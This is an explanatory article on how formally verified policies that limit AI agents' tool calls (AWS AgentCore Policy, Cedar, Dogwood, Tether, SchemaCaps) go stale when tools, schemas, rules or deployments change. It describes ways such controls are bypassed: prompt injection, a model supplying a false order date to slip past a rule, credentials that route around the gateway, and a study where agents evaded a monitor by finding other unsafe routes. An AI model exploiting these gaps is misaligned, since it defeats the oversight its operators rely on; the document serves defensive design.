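# Keeping verified agent policies valid as tools, APIs and regulations change

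## What a verified agent policy guarantees

A verified agent policy is a set of rules that limits what an AI agent may do, written in a formal language so that software can prove statements about it. A retailer might want proof that its customer-service agent can never issue a refund above a fixed amount, whatever a customer types and however badly the model misjudges the request. The proof describes the agent's tools, its environment and the rule it must follow as they were when the proof was made. If a tool provider later updates its software, the company swaps models or legislators amend a law, whether the proof is still useful depends on what it established.

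*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as models and tools that run in a loop. The model is a large language model, which only produces text. A program called the orchestrator finds tool requests in that text, makes the calls, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. A tool is a function such as "send email" or "issue refund". It usually runs on someone else's server, and the agent calls it through an API (application programming interface), the set of calls that a program accepts from other programs.

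The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. A server publishes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. For example, the refund tool in the Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has the name `process_refund`, a one-sentence description, and a schema with a single required argument, `amount`, an integer that stands for dollars. None of this information determines what the server does when it receives a call.

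A policy is the set of rules that decide which tool calls are allowed, and the enforcement point is the component that checks each call against those rules before it takes effect. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for keeping that component outside the model. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an attacker can steer one by planting instructions in a customer's message or a tool's reply (prompt injection). The same attack can defeat restrictions written into the model's own instructions. But the model can affect the world only through the calls the orchestrator makes for it, and a check at that boundary does not depend on how the model behaves.

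AWS sells such a check, called AgentCore Policy. It decides which calls get through AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and tools. It has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation decisions.

### One refund, from proposal to effect

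In a worked example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, the model proposes a call to the refund tool for order 12345, with an amount of 450. The proposal is only text, so nothing has happened yet. The orchestrator sends it to the gateway as an MCP message, together with a token that identifies the user. The gateway uses the message and token to build an authorisation request with four parts: the principal (who is asking, taken from the token), the action (which tool), the resource (which gateway) and the context (the arguments of the call).

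The policy engine checks this request against every policy it holds. It allows the request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, and refuses it otherwise. In the example, the only rule permits refunds when the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. Both conditions hold, so the gateway passes the call to the tool, which pays the customer. If the model had proposed 900, the tool would not have received the call.

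### A limit of "$500 or less"

A similar rule appears in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with the business requirements written above it. Only the user John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The policy that AWS presents as enforcing these requirements has the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, so John cannot refund exactly $500, although the requirement lets him. Just below the code, AWS accurately describes the policy as allowing amounts less than $500. The overview with order 12345 has the same condition but never says "or less", so its code is correct, and the error here is only that the code doesn't match the requirement written outside it.

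An error at a single dollar value is hard to catch by machine because the policy still names a real tool and compares a number with a number. Ordinary testing can miss it too. The getting-started tutorial sets a limit of "under 1000 dollars" and tests refunds of $500 and $2,000. These tests give the same results whether the code uses "less than" or "at most"; only a refund of exactly $1,000 would distinguish them.

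AWS also lets owners write their rules in English and has a model translate them into policy code. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, validation can establish that a policy is well formed, but a person still has to judge whether it means what its author meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from prose into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. That language is not Cedar, so the figure does not measure the error rate of AWS's translator, but it does suggest that people should check translated policies before relying on them.

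### Assumptions, policy, property

The sample policy errs on the cautious side by allowing only refunds below 500. The retailer can therefore prove that every refund call the policy allows has an amount of at most 500. A proof that the policy allows John every refund of at most 500 would fail, because the policy denies him a refund of exactly 500. Calling the policy "verified" is uninformative unless one states which property was proved.

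Results of this kind share a general form:

*A* ∧ *P* ⇒ *F*

If the policy *P* is in force and the assumptions *A* about the tools, the model and the environment hold, then the property *F* holds. A certificate records which property was established, for which configuration and under which assumptions. The proof about the refund policy concerns requests, but the retailer cares about money leaving its account, and *A* is needed to draw conclusions about the money from the proof about requests.

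Part of *A* concerns the schema. The policy engine uses a translation of the tools' input schemas. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, this translation turns an integer into Cedar's whole-number type and a general number into a decimal. The policy also relies on the `amount` field holding the refund in dollars. If the tool counted in cents, a limit of 500 would mean five dollars. The tutorial's schema sets no minimum, so a refund of minus 200 also satisfies "less than 500", and what such a call does depends entirely on the tool.

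A second part of *A* concerns the tool's effects. An ordinary Cedar condition checks the arguments of a call but not the resulting payment, so we have to assume that a call with the amount 450 pays out 450 dollars, once, to the customer who placed the order.

The policy must also get its facts from a reliable source. AWS distinguishes between facts in the user's token, which the model cannot alter, and the arguments of the call, which the model writes. In one AWS example, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and AWS concludes that the system will always deny such refunds. But the rule reads the order date from the call's arguments. If the model supplies a more recent date, by mistake or because an attacker planted it, the refund gets past the rule unless the tool looks up the date itself.

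A verified policy also needs what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that every route to an effect must pass through the check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes AgentCore Policy as intercepting all agent traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent that also holds a password for the payment system can bypass the gateway.

Correct translation from prose also belongs on the list, although *A* and *P* can imply *F* even when *F* is the wrong property. In that case the implication is still true, but it doesn't support the use the retailer makes of it.

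By design, *A* can contain almost nothing about the model. AWS treats the model as an untrusted actor, and the property covers every request that any model could make.

### From schema validation to machine-checked proof

The check that takes the least work is schema validation. AWS's *CreatePolicy* explains that when an owner submits a policy, the service compares it with the schema it generated from the gateway's tools. This catches a misspelt tool name, a nonexistent argument, or a comparison between text and a number, but it doesn't test whether 500 is the right limit.

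Solvers can check more than this. Cedar Analysis, which AWS runs when owners write or attach policies, turns a policy into a logical formula and looks for requests that would make it true or false. It can find that a rule requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" will never permit anything, or that one rule cancels another. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an editor adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the change looks like a tightening, because it allows an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product that the old version blocked. Applied to the refund limit, the same technique would look for an amount that is at most 500 but not less than 500, and would return 500. To make that comparison possible, someone must first write the intended rule down a second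 time.

Cedar's analysis covers all possible requests but considers each one separately. Ten refunds of $450 to the same customer would each satisfy the sample policy. AWS released Dogwood to handle sequences of requests by adding conditions on what has already happened in a session, such as a running total. Owners now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that a policy set that uses the new history conditions loses the formal analysis that Cedar allows. *A* also grows, because someone must now vouch for the event log and its timestamps.

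The history conditions have a problem similar to the $500 one. InfoQ repeats an AWS example with a $5,000 cap on transfers, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. Two rules that differ by one word are both valid code but give different results: a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third.

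*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) recovers proof for sequences of actions in a different setting, where agents type commands into a computer's terminal. In its running example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then runs the identical upload command again. A monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and reduces these to abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Every file carries a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order), and a copy takes the label of its source. The report file is therefore Sensitive after the second command, and the policy blocks its upload.

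The policy is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proof must show that no finite sequence of actions run under the policy ends in a state the owner has defined as bad. Tests cannot try every sequence, so the proof uses induction. For example, the owner may require that the agent's working context never rise above the label Sensitive. The context starts at or below Sensitive. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can raise it, and each raises it at most to the label of the incoming data. The policy refuses both actions for anything labelled Secret. Every permitted step therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of steps.

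Sistla and colleagues have a language model write the proofs, which is harmless because Lean checks every step. They proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy, including that Secret data never leaves the local hosts and that the agent gains no higher privileges once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

The theorem is about abstract actions, so *A* must include the claim that Tether's tracing component translates real commands into the right ones. The researchers tested this claim but did not prove it. When they set an adversarial agent against the system, 40% of attacks succeeded on an early version and none on the third. One reason the early attacks succeeded was that the tracer missed hard links, which give a single file two names, and no proof about abstract actions could have exposed that gap.

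### The policy, the enforcement and the agent's work

The proof for a verified agent policy supports the claim that the policy has the property. It does not show that the enforcement point applies the policy or that the agent does its job well, although people who call an agent "verified" often confuse these three claims.

Proving properties of a policy doesn't show that the policy is enforced, so enforcement needs separate evidence. An AgentCore policy engine can run in a mode that logs its decisions without acting on them. Every theorem about the policy still holds in that mode, but a $5,000 refund that the policy forbids would be paid anyway. Tether narrows this gap in one respect, because the definition used in the Lean proofs is the same one that runs as the monitor. Users still have to trust the tracer, the operating system and the network proxy.

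In the example, the agent can refund $450 to a customer who was owed nothing without breaking any rule. Tether blocked all 344 attack runs whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs, which is a strong result within its scope. But Sistla and colleagues also found that 28.2% of the runs in one of their two benchmarks, and 22.1% in the other, could be judged only by reading the content of what the agent did, such as a malicious edit to a file it was allowed to edit. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its tasks properly. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues ask for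 replication before anyone relies on the numbers.

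## How a correct proof stops applying

If the proof of the theorem *A* ∧ *P* ⇒ *F* is correct, the implication remains true however the refund tool changes. But the retailer can conclude from it that its agent follows the refund rule today only if three things are true today: the assumptions *A* hold, *P* is the policy in force, and the property *F* still expresses the rule it stands for, here the company's limit of $500 per refund.

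A certificate is stale when at least one of these facts was true on the day of issue and has since become false.

When an assumption fails, the certificate is stale and no longer shows whether *F* is true. The retailer has lost its reason for believing that no refund exceeds $500, though the limit may still hold. Some changes don't make a certificate stale. If the payment provider rewords the description of `process_refund`, nothing in *A* changes and the certificate remains valid. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which concerns the stored instructions that agents follow for recurring jobs, makes the same distinction. It counts a change as drift only if it breaks something the instructions rely on, and its benchmark includes harmless edits to text and values to catch detectors that raise false alarms.

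A stale certificate looks the same as a current one. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes agents that certify which words they use in the same way. A word can stay on the certified list after the agents start using it differently, and according to the paper, such "stale certificates provide false confidence".

### Faulty proofs and forbidden actions

A faulty proof never supported its conclusion, either because the logic contains an error or because an assumption was false from the start, as when Tether's tracer missed hard links. If the retailer's certificate was faulty, it has to review every refund made since the certificate was issued. If the certificate instead went stale in June, the refunds it covered in May are still valid.

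The two are easy to mix up in practice. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) examined a scanner that assesses the short descriptions of servers in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue. Of the 18,543 verdicts then in use, 747 referred to a description that the registry no longer carried. All 747 looked like verdicts that had aged, but in 379 cases the description was already gone from the registry when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was using an old copy. Only the other 368 had gone stale in the sense used here.

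A violation by the agent is also different from a stale certificate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) discusses customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable reservations. The model is instructed to follow a text that forbids this, but the booking tool accepts any well-formed call, so no error appears. Nothing had changed in this case; the model failed to apply a rule that was already in force. Conversely, a certificate can be stale for months while the agent does nothing wrong.

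### Five kinds of change

Some changes are visible in a tool's interface, meaning its published name, description or input schema. Suppose the payment provider adds an optional `currency` argument to `process_refund`. Every old call still works, and the policy still compares the amount with 500, but a refund of 450 pounds is more than $500 whenever a pound is worth more than about $1.11. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real command-running tool whose interface changed in this way when it gained an argument for choosing the shell.

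A hidden change alters what a tool does but leaves its interface the same. Suppose the provider starts reading amounts as cents instead of dollars. The schema still lists an integer called `amount`, but a call for 450 now pays $4.50. Refunds stay within the $500 limit because the policy now allows nothing above $4.99. However, the certificate is stale and customers get a hundredth of what they are owed. If another retailer's tool had always counted in cents, with a limit of 50,000, and then switched to dollars, the policy would let through a refund of $49,999.

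Hidden changes can be publicly documented. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on 60 changes described in the release notes of Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one, Python's `sum()` function returns a more accurate total than before, which no longer matches the totals stored in a company's ledger, but the call succeeds without an error. Access rules can change in the same way. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that one release of a database server altered data in its read-only mode, while a later release refused the identical call. Replacing the model behind an agent is also a hidden change, but a policy certificate usually remains valid afterward.

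The retailer can also revise the policy itself. Suppose it notices that John cannot refund exactly $500 and changes "less than" to "at most". The new policy still allows no refund above $500, so the property still holds, but the certificate covers only the old policy, and the new one needs its own proof. If the retailer had instead added a rule letting managers refund any amount, the property would be false, but the old certificate would be unchanged.

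Outside rules can change while all the software stays the same. If the finance department lowers the limit to $300, the policy still enforces the $500 limit and the theorem is still true, but the agent can now pay refunds that the company forbids. If the department instead raises the limit to $700, the certificate is also stale, but this is harmless because a refund of at most $500 is within the new limit.

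The last kind is a change in deployment, such as new credentials, new users or new tasks. Suppose the retailer gives the agent a password for the payment system so that it can look up old transactions. If the password also allows payments, the agent can now issue a refund without going through the gateway, and the assumption of complete mediation fails. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each agent in a bank carry a profile with a machine-readable list of the changes that void the profile. The list includes new access, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control and new ways for agents to delegate work to one another. It also includes a new model, if that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. The profile needs this last condition because it rests on tested behaviour, but a proof about every possible request does not need it.

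One event can fall under several of these headings. For example, a release might add `currency` and change how the tool rounds. Sorting changes by source helps a company decide where to look for them, but a change's source does not determine whether the certificate still applies. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues for defining the trigger for rechecking in terms of the claim, whatever the source of the change. For the refund policy, that means checking after each change whether *A* still holds, whether *P* is still in force and whether *F* still expresses the rule.

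### "It was verified and nobody changed it"

People who rely on an old certificate usually have an argument in mind, though they seldom write it out. In full it goes like this:

1. On the day of approval, a checker proved that *A* and *P* give *F*.
2. On that day *A* held, *P* was in force, and *F* expressed the refund rule.
3. Since then, nobody has changed the policy or the agent.
4. So *A* holds today, *P* is in force today, and *F* expresses today's rule.
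5. So the agent keeps to the refund rule today.

The proof is mathematical, so it remains correct, and what was true on the day of approval is still a fact about that day. The retailer's records may well show that nobody has changed the policy or the agent. The mistake is in the step to the fourth line. The records show that *P* is the same, but they show very little about *A*, most of which concerns a payment server that another company runs, and nothing about the rule, which the finance department or a legislature controls.

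The conclusion would follow if the third premise were stronger and said that nobody anywhere has changed the rule or anything that *A* describes, but the retailer has no record that supports this. The original wording is persuasive because "it" refers to the retailer's own files when we check the premise and to the whole arrangement when we draw the conclusion.

Running the proof again doesn't help, because the checker starts from the same *A* and will accept the proof again. *Beyond Component Testing* describes a similar problem with tests, where a claim made at release can go stale without the system ever failing a release-time test. The retailer has to check the assumptions, which it can do only if somebody wrote them down. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) therefore recommends that every delegated action carry a record of the conditions under which its authority was assumed to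 apply.

The argument's conclusion would still usually be correct if tools rarely changed, because "nobody on our side changed it" would then almost always mean that nothing had changed.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how tools themselves change. It uses the release histories of 515 MCP servers from npm, a public library of software packages, covering 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed 22.1%, a total of 54.6%.

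The 54.6% figure counts any modification, including a reworded description. Rewording is among the most common changes in the sample, so many of these changes would not invalidate a certificate. The figure can't be converted to a yearly rate, because each server's history runs from its own first release to its own last. It also misses some of the changes that matter most here. It covers only the initial tools, so it excludes any added later, and it would count a tool as unchanged even if the tool began to treat dollars as cents. Liu and colleagues also had to discard packages that no longer ran, which reduced the sample from 1,461 to 515.

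In a separate sample, they tested 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, which they attribute mainly to compatibility conflicts after updates. These figures measure whether a server responds, which is a serious matter for a company whose agent depends on it. They have much less to do with the refund limit, because a refund tool that is down can't issue any refunds.

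Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the whole official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026, with 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and the percentages refer to that group:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or endpoints | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
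| Remote endpoint moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change is "silent" in this census if every identifier stays the same while the meaning or destination changes. Most silent changes are probably rewritten descriptions, since 36.4% of the servers had one and the census counts them all as silent. The 370 servers that moved to a new host are more worrying for a policy owner, because the agent's calls now go to a different machine under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

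The registry doesn't hold tool definitions, so the census of its 72,606 version records would miss both tool changes in the refund example (the new `currency` argument and the switch to cents). The census also counts many edits to blurbs that no policy depends on.

Bharti's study of the same registry found less change. Over 89 days in the spring and summer of 2026, 75.2% of server entries never changed, and only 11.9% changed within 30 days. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with a single version and covers almost a year. The same 4,547 servers make up 21% of the whole registry. Because changes are so concentrated, an average rate is a poor guide for any particular company, whose exposure depends on whether its few tools come from the most active servers. Bharti also points out that a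 stable entry is no evidence of a stable tool, because a server's tools can change without any change to its entry.

Hidden changes can be detected only by calling the tools. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale, repeating identical calls to 59 tools on 16 servers for eleven weeks, with each server's version number fixed. Seven tools gave different answers. Three report the weather, so their answers should vary. Another three changed only the text of their error messages, after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same version numbers. The likely cause is a supporting library whose version was not fixed. The seventh recommends pages of AWS documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the originals and by day 55 had reached the maximum difference on the researchers' scale.

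On a strict reading, perhaps one tool in 59 changed in a way that should concern anyone. That rate is low, but the sample contained only read-only tools that need no password, whereas a refund tool changes data and requires one. The results from the reinstalled servers also undermine the common argument that fixing the version number keeps the behaviour the same.

None of these studies measures how often certificates stop applying, because none starts from a list of assumptions. They do show that "nobody on our side changed it" is weak evidence over months.

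### Agents do worse on changed tools

Liu and colleagues also tested how well agents cope with change. They had a language model rewrite the code of 123 of their servers over successive rounds, applying in each round one of 11 types of change they had found in the real histories. Agents built on 12 models then attempted 201 tasks, first with the original tools and later with the altered ones. Another model graded how fully the agents completed each task, on a scale from 1 to 10.

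| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
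| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Most of the stronger models lost a tenth or more of their score, with Claude Opus 4.6 the main exception. The weakest models' scores were already too low to fall much. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools hardly lowered them.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with real older versions of some servers, and scores on those versions were again lower, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. They take this as confirmation, but some of the gap may come from functions that the older versions lacked, since the tasks appear to have been written for the current tools. The 123 servers also exclude any that need an access key, which rules out tools like the retailer's.

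*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on services that pass through six successive versions. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, did best, completing 42.3% of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 30.0%. These figures pool all six versions, so they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from change. In a side experiment that comes closer to measuring this, GPT-5.5 completed 39.6% of tasks with working notes that the researchers had frozen at the first version, and 40.8% with notes that they kept up to date. For the older DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 33.9% and 36.8%.

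The scores measure whether the agent did what the user wanted, and *F* concerns what the agent must never do, so a falling score doesn't show that the agent has begun to break its rules. An agent that makes no calls scores zero and never exceeds the refund limit. An agent can also succeed at a task in Δτ-Bench and still break a rule, because the benchmark counts a task as a success if the agent made all the required changes to the database, even if it also made others.

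Most of these failures do not violate a prohibition. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. After an edit to a parameter's description, the agent looked up station codes, then searched only one station in each city, so it missed trains and its score fell from perfect to 5. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B on two sets of tasks after renaming arguments, adding outdated examples to descriptions and adding similar-looking tools. The model failed 22 tasks in one set and 45 in the other that it had solved before the changes. Its call was invalid or incomplete in 20 of the 22 and all of the 45. A refund tool that checks its input would reject such a call and issue no refund.

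The two remaining failures were valid calls with the wrong content, which could do harm. But the theorem about the refund policy also covers requests from a confused model. A falling score is still a reason to find out what changed in the tools, because the same change may have broken an assumption. A steady or rising score doesn't show that the assumptions still hold. With the new `currency` argument, the agent could serve British customers it previously had to turn away, so its score would improve even though its certificate was out of date.

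## Tool changes that show in the interface

Comparing the refund tool's old and new schemas shows the new `currency` argument, but deciding whether it matters is harder. Software developers have a standard test for interface changes called backward compatibility, which requires every previously valid call to remain valid. A policy owner might conclude that the old approval can stand if the change passes this test.

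The MCP server Desktop Commander provides a counterexample. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted only the text of a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, an argument that accepts any string and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call remained valid. But suppose a company had approved the tool under a policy that searches the command text for the deletion commands of a Unix shell. The text `import os; os.remove("ledger.db")` only causes an error in such a shell, so the policy doesn't need to block it. If the agent can name Python as the shell, the same text deletes a file, and the unchanged policy still allows it.

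Compatibility only means that a tool still accepts the calls it accepted before. An approval has to cover everything the agent can do now, including any new calls, and even the old calls can have different effects. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server both accept a request that gives only a name for a new repository, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public and 1.4.0 makes it private. An operator who rolls back from 1.4.0 to 1.3.0 therefore gets public repositories from calls that used to create private ones.

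### What the agent can newly choose

Ameur and colleagues propose SchemaCaps, a rule for deciding whether an approval remains valid after a schema change. It runs in the client, the program that connects an agent to MCP servers. For each approved tool, the client stores the server's identity, a fingerprint of the approved input schema, the arguments seen so far, and the policy. It allows a call only if the approved schema accepts the call and the policy holds. When the server publishes a new schema, the client either silently attaches the existing approval to it (re-binding) or suspends the tool and prompts the person who approved it.

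Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the action acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how the action runs. `shell` and a web address to which a tool sends its results are authority-bearing, while search filters, page numbers and free text are not. The client's owner records arguments' roles in a file, and the client never takes them from the server. The client treats any argument missing from the file as authority-bearing, so by default, when there is no file, it treats every argument that way.

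The refund tool shows why that default is sensible. `currency` determines whether 450 means dollars or pounds, but an owner who followed the definition closely might mark it harmless because it changes neither the target of a refund nor its destination.

Because a call can omit an argument, SchemaCaps compares effective values. An argument's effective value is the value given in the call or, if the call omits it, the default declared in the schema. If the schema declares no default, the effective value is ⊥, which means that the server sets the value. A policy must state whether it accepts ⊥. With GitHub's server, a call that explicitly requested a private repository had the same meaning in both versions, so a policy that rejected ⊥ for this argument would have prevented the surprise.

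Write [*S*] for the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts, and *K* for the authority-bearing arguments. The projection π<sub>K</sub>[*S*] is the set of combinations of effective values that the arguments in *K* take across those calls. A change from *S* to *S′* gives the agent no new authority if

π<sub>K</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>K</sub>[*S*]

The condition is that every combination possible under the new schema was already possible under the old one. Backward compatibility is the opposite inclusion, over whole calls, [*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]. Under Desktop Commander's old schema, the tool rejected the `shell` argument, so its only effective value was ⊥. The new schema also allows any string, which was not possible before, so the first condition fails and the client has to ask.

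Some schemas are open, meaning they accept fields they don't declare. *K* therefore also has an entry for each object's undeclared fields. Without this entry, a server could widen a tool in two steps, first opening an object to arbitrary fields and then declaring a `webhookUrl` field, which would add nothing new because the object would already accept it.

A change can be compatible or not, and can widen the agent's authority or not, in any combination:

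| | No new authority | New authority |
|---|---|---|
| **All old calls still work** | A server rewords the explanation of an argument inside the schema | Desktop Commander adds an optional `shell` |
| **Some old calls fail** | The refund tool makes an optional `reason` compulsory | The refund tool adds a compulsory `currency` |

A client that checks for compatibility requests confirmation for every change in the bottom row, including the required `reason`, which may break the agent's calls but can't lead to a larger refund. It doesn't request confirmation for `shell`. A client that uses SchemaCaps requests confirmation for the changes in the right-hand column.

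### When checking one argument at a time is enough

The definition compares combinations of values. Comparing one argument at a time is far easier for a program, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a tool identifies a document by `id` or `full_path` and its schema requires at least one of them, but a new release requires neither. Each argument on its own has the same possible values as before, because callers could already omit either one if they gave the other. But callers can now omit both, which leaves the server to pick the document.

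The shortcut is sound if the old schema allowed every combination of the values it allowed for each argument, which Ameur and colleagues call the product condition. Suppose a deployment tool accepted "EU" or "US" as its region and "test" or "live" as its mode, in all four pairings. A new version that adds no region or mode can't allow a new pairing. To check this condition, the client looks for schema keywords that tie neighbouring arguments together, such as "any of" or "if". If one appears above an authority-bearing argument, the client treats the answer as unknown and asks.

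### The re-binding rule

When a server publishes a new definition of an approved tool, the client goes through these steps in order:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed. The client judges this by the server's reported name and a fingerprint of the command that launches it.
2. Suspend it if the client's owner has relabelled a known argument as harmless.
3. Suspend it if the server has raised one of the tool's hints, for example by dropping "read-only" or adding "destructive".
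4. Keep the approval and stop if the input schema is the same, even if the description or title is new.
5. Suspend the tool if the old schema fails the product condition or contains a reference that the client can't resolve.
6. Go through every argument that the owner hasn't marked harmless. Suspend the tool if an argument is new on a closed object, has become optional, newly accepts an empty "null" value or has a different default. Do the same if the server removed an argument that was compulsory or had a default, opened an object to undeclared fields, or declared a field beyond the type it had allowed for undeclared ones.
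7. For the same arguments, suspend the tool unless a checking program confirms that the new values all lie within the old ones.

If nothing triggers a suspension, the client attaches the approval to the new schema and adds a signed entry to its log. A suspended tool is hidden from the model until the person responsible accepts the new version, tightens the policy or refuses. A later release can also end the suspension if it adds nothing to the schema that the approval is still attached to.

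The fourth step leaves a gap, because an attacker can put instructions to the model in a tool's description. This matters little for a verified policy, since the property also covers requests from a misled model. A user who approved the tool without a policy doesn't have that protection.

### What the Coq proof covers

Ameur and colleagues checked part of their argument in Coq, a proof checker like Lean. The proof covers the definition of non-amplification, the soundness of the one-at-a-time check under the product condition, and a result about chains of updates. If each silent re-binding stays within the schema before it, the last schema stays within the first, so a server can't accumulate authority through many small releases. Another result extends the guarantee from requests to their effects, but it assumes the server does no more than the arguments permit. A hidden change breaks this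 assumption, and comparing schemas can't reveal it.

The proof also takes each single step as given, and those steps depend on ordinary software that Ameur and colleagues tested but did not verify. No program can decide in every case whether one schema accepts only what another accepts. The existing checker they built on wrongly answered "yes" on 4 of their 17 probes, and all four errors involved true-or-false arguments. They corrected that case and added a random search for counterexamples that runs before the client accepts a "yes".

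The researchers then generated 600 schema changes, each small enough for a program to check by listing every possibility. Of these, 330 widened the agent's authority. The version of the rule that the conference reviewers had seen raised no question about 27 of the 330. In 24 of those 27, the new schema had dropped an argument that was required or had a default, which let the server choose its value. The error was in a step that the Coq proof assumed, not in the proof itself. The corrected rule raised questions about all 330 changes, and about all 333 widening changes in a second batch. It also raised questions about 123 of the 270 changes in the first batch that widened nothing. The test provides weaker evidence about large schemas, because the researchers had to discard changes with too many possibilities to list.

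### Widening changes in 39 real servers

Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 to see whether compatible changes widen authority in practice. The sample combined official reference servers with heavily downloaded third-party ones. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between successive releases. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument or let the tool accept undeclared fields.

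Many of the 412 are probably harmless, since the count includes changes to filters and page limits. To find the ones that matter, the researchers first flagged 84 changes whose argument names suggested authority. Two researchers then labelled 176 cases separately, and a third settled the 29 disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 more that the name search had missed. At least 76 of the 580 compatible changes, about 13%, therefore added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Examples include a `webhookUrl` in Firecrawl's server and a target project in GitLab's. When the researchers replayed six such updates, a compatibility rule kept the approval in all six cases, while SchemaCaps suspended the tool each time.

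The 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two of those servers account for 62 of the changes. A mobile-automation server added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, and an error-tracking server added a region address to 15. Ameur and colleagues therefore present the pilot as evidence that such changes exist and do not estimate how common they are. The sample also leaves out servers reached over the web and servers that respond only to real credentials. The server for a payment provider's refund tool would probably fall into both groups.

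### How often people would have to approve again

The same releases show how many requests for re-approval each rule would produce for tools that already existed:

| The client asks again after | Requests | Compatible widening changes accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the schema, description or title | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| A change that SchemaCaps can't clear (no arguments marked harmless) | 645 | 0 |
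| Any change not shown to be compatible | 617 | 412 |

Going by compatibility produces only 28 fewer requests than SchemaCaps and lets through all 412 compatible widening changes. At least 323 of its 617 requests are also wasted, because they concern changes that broke old calls but gave the agent nothing new.

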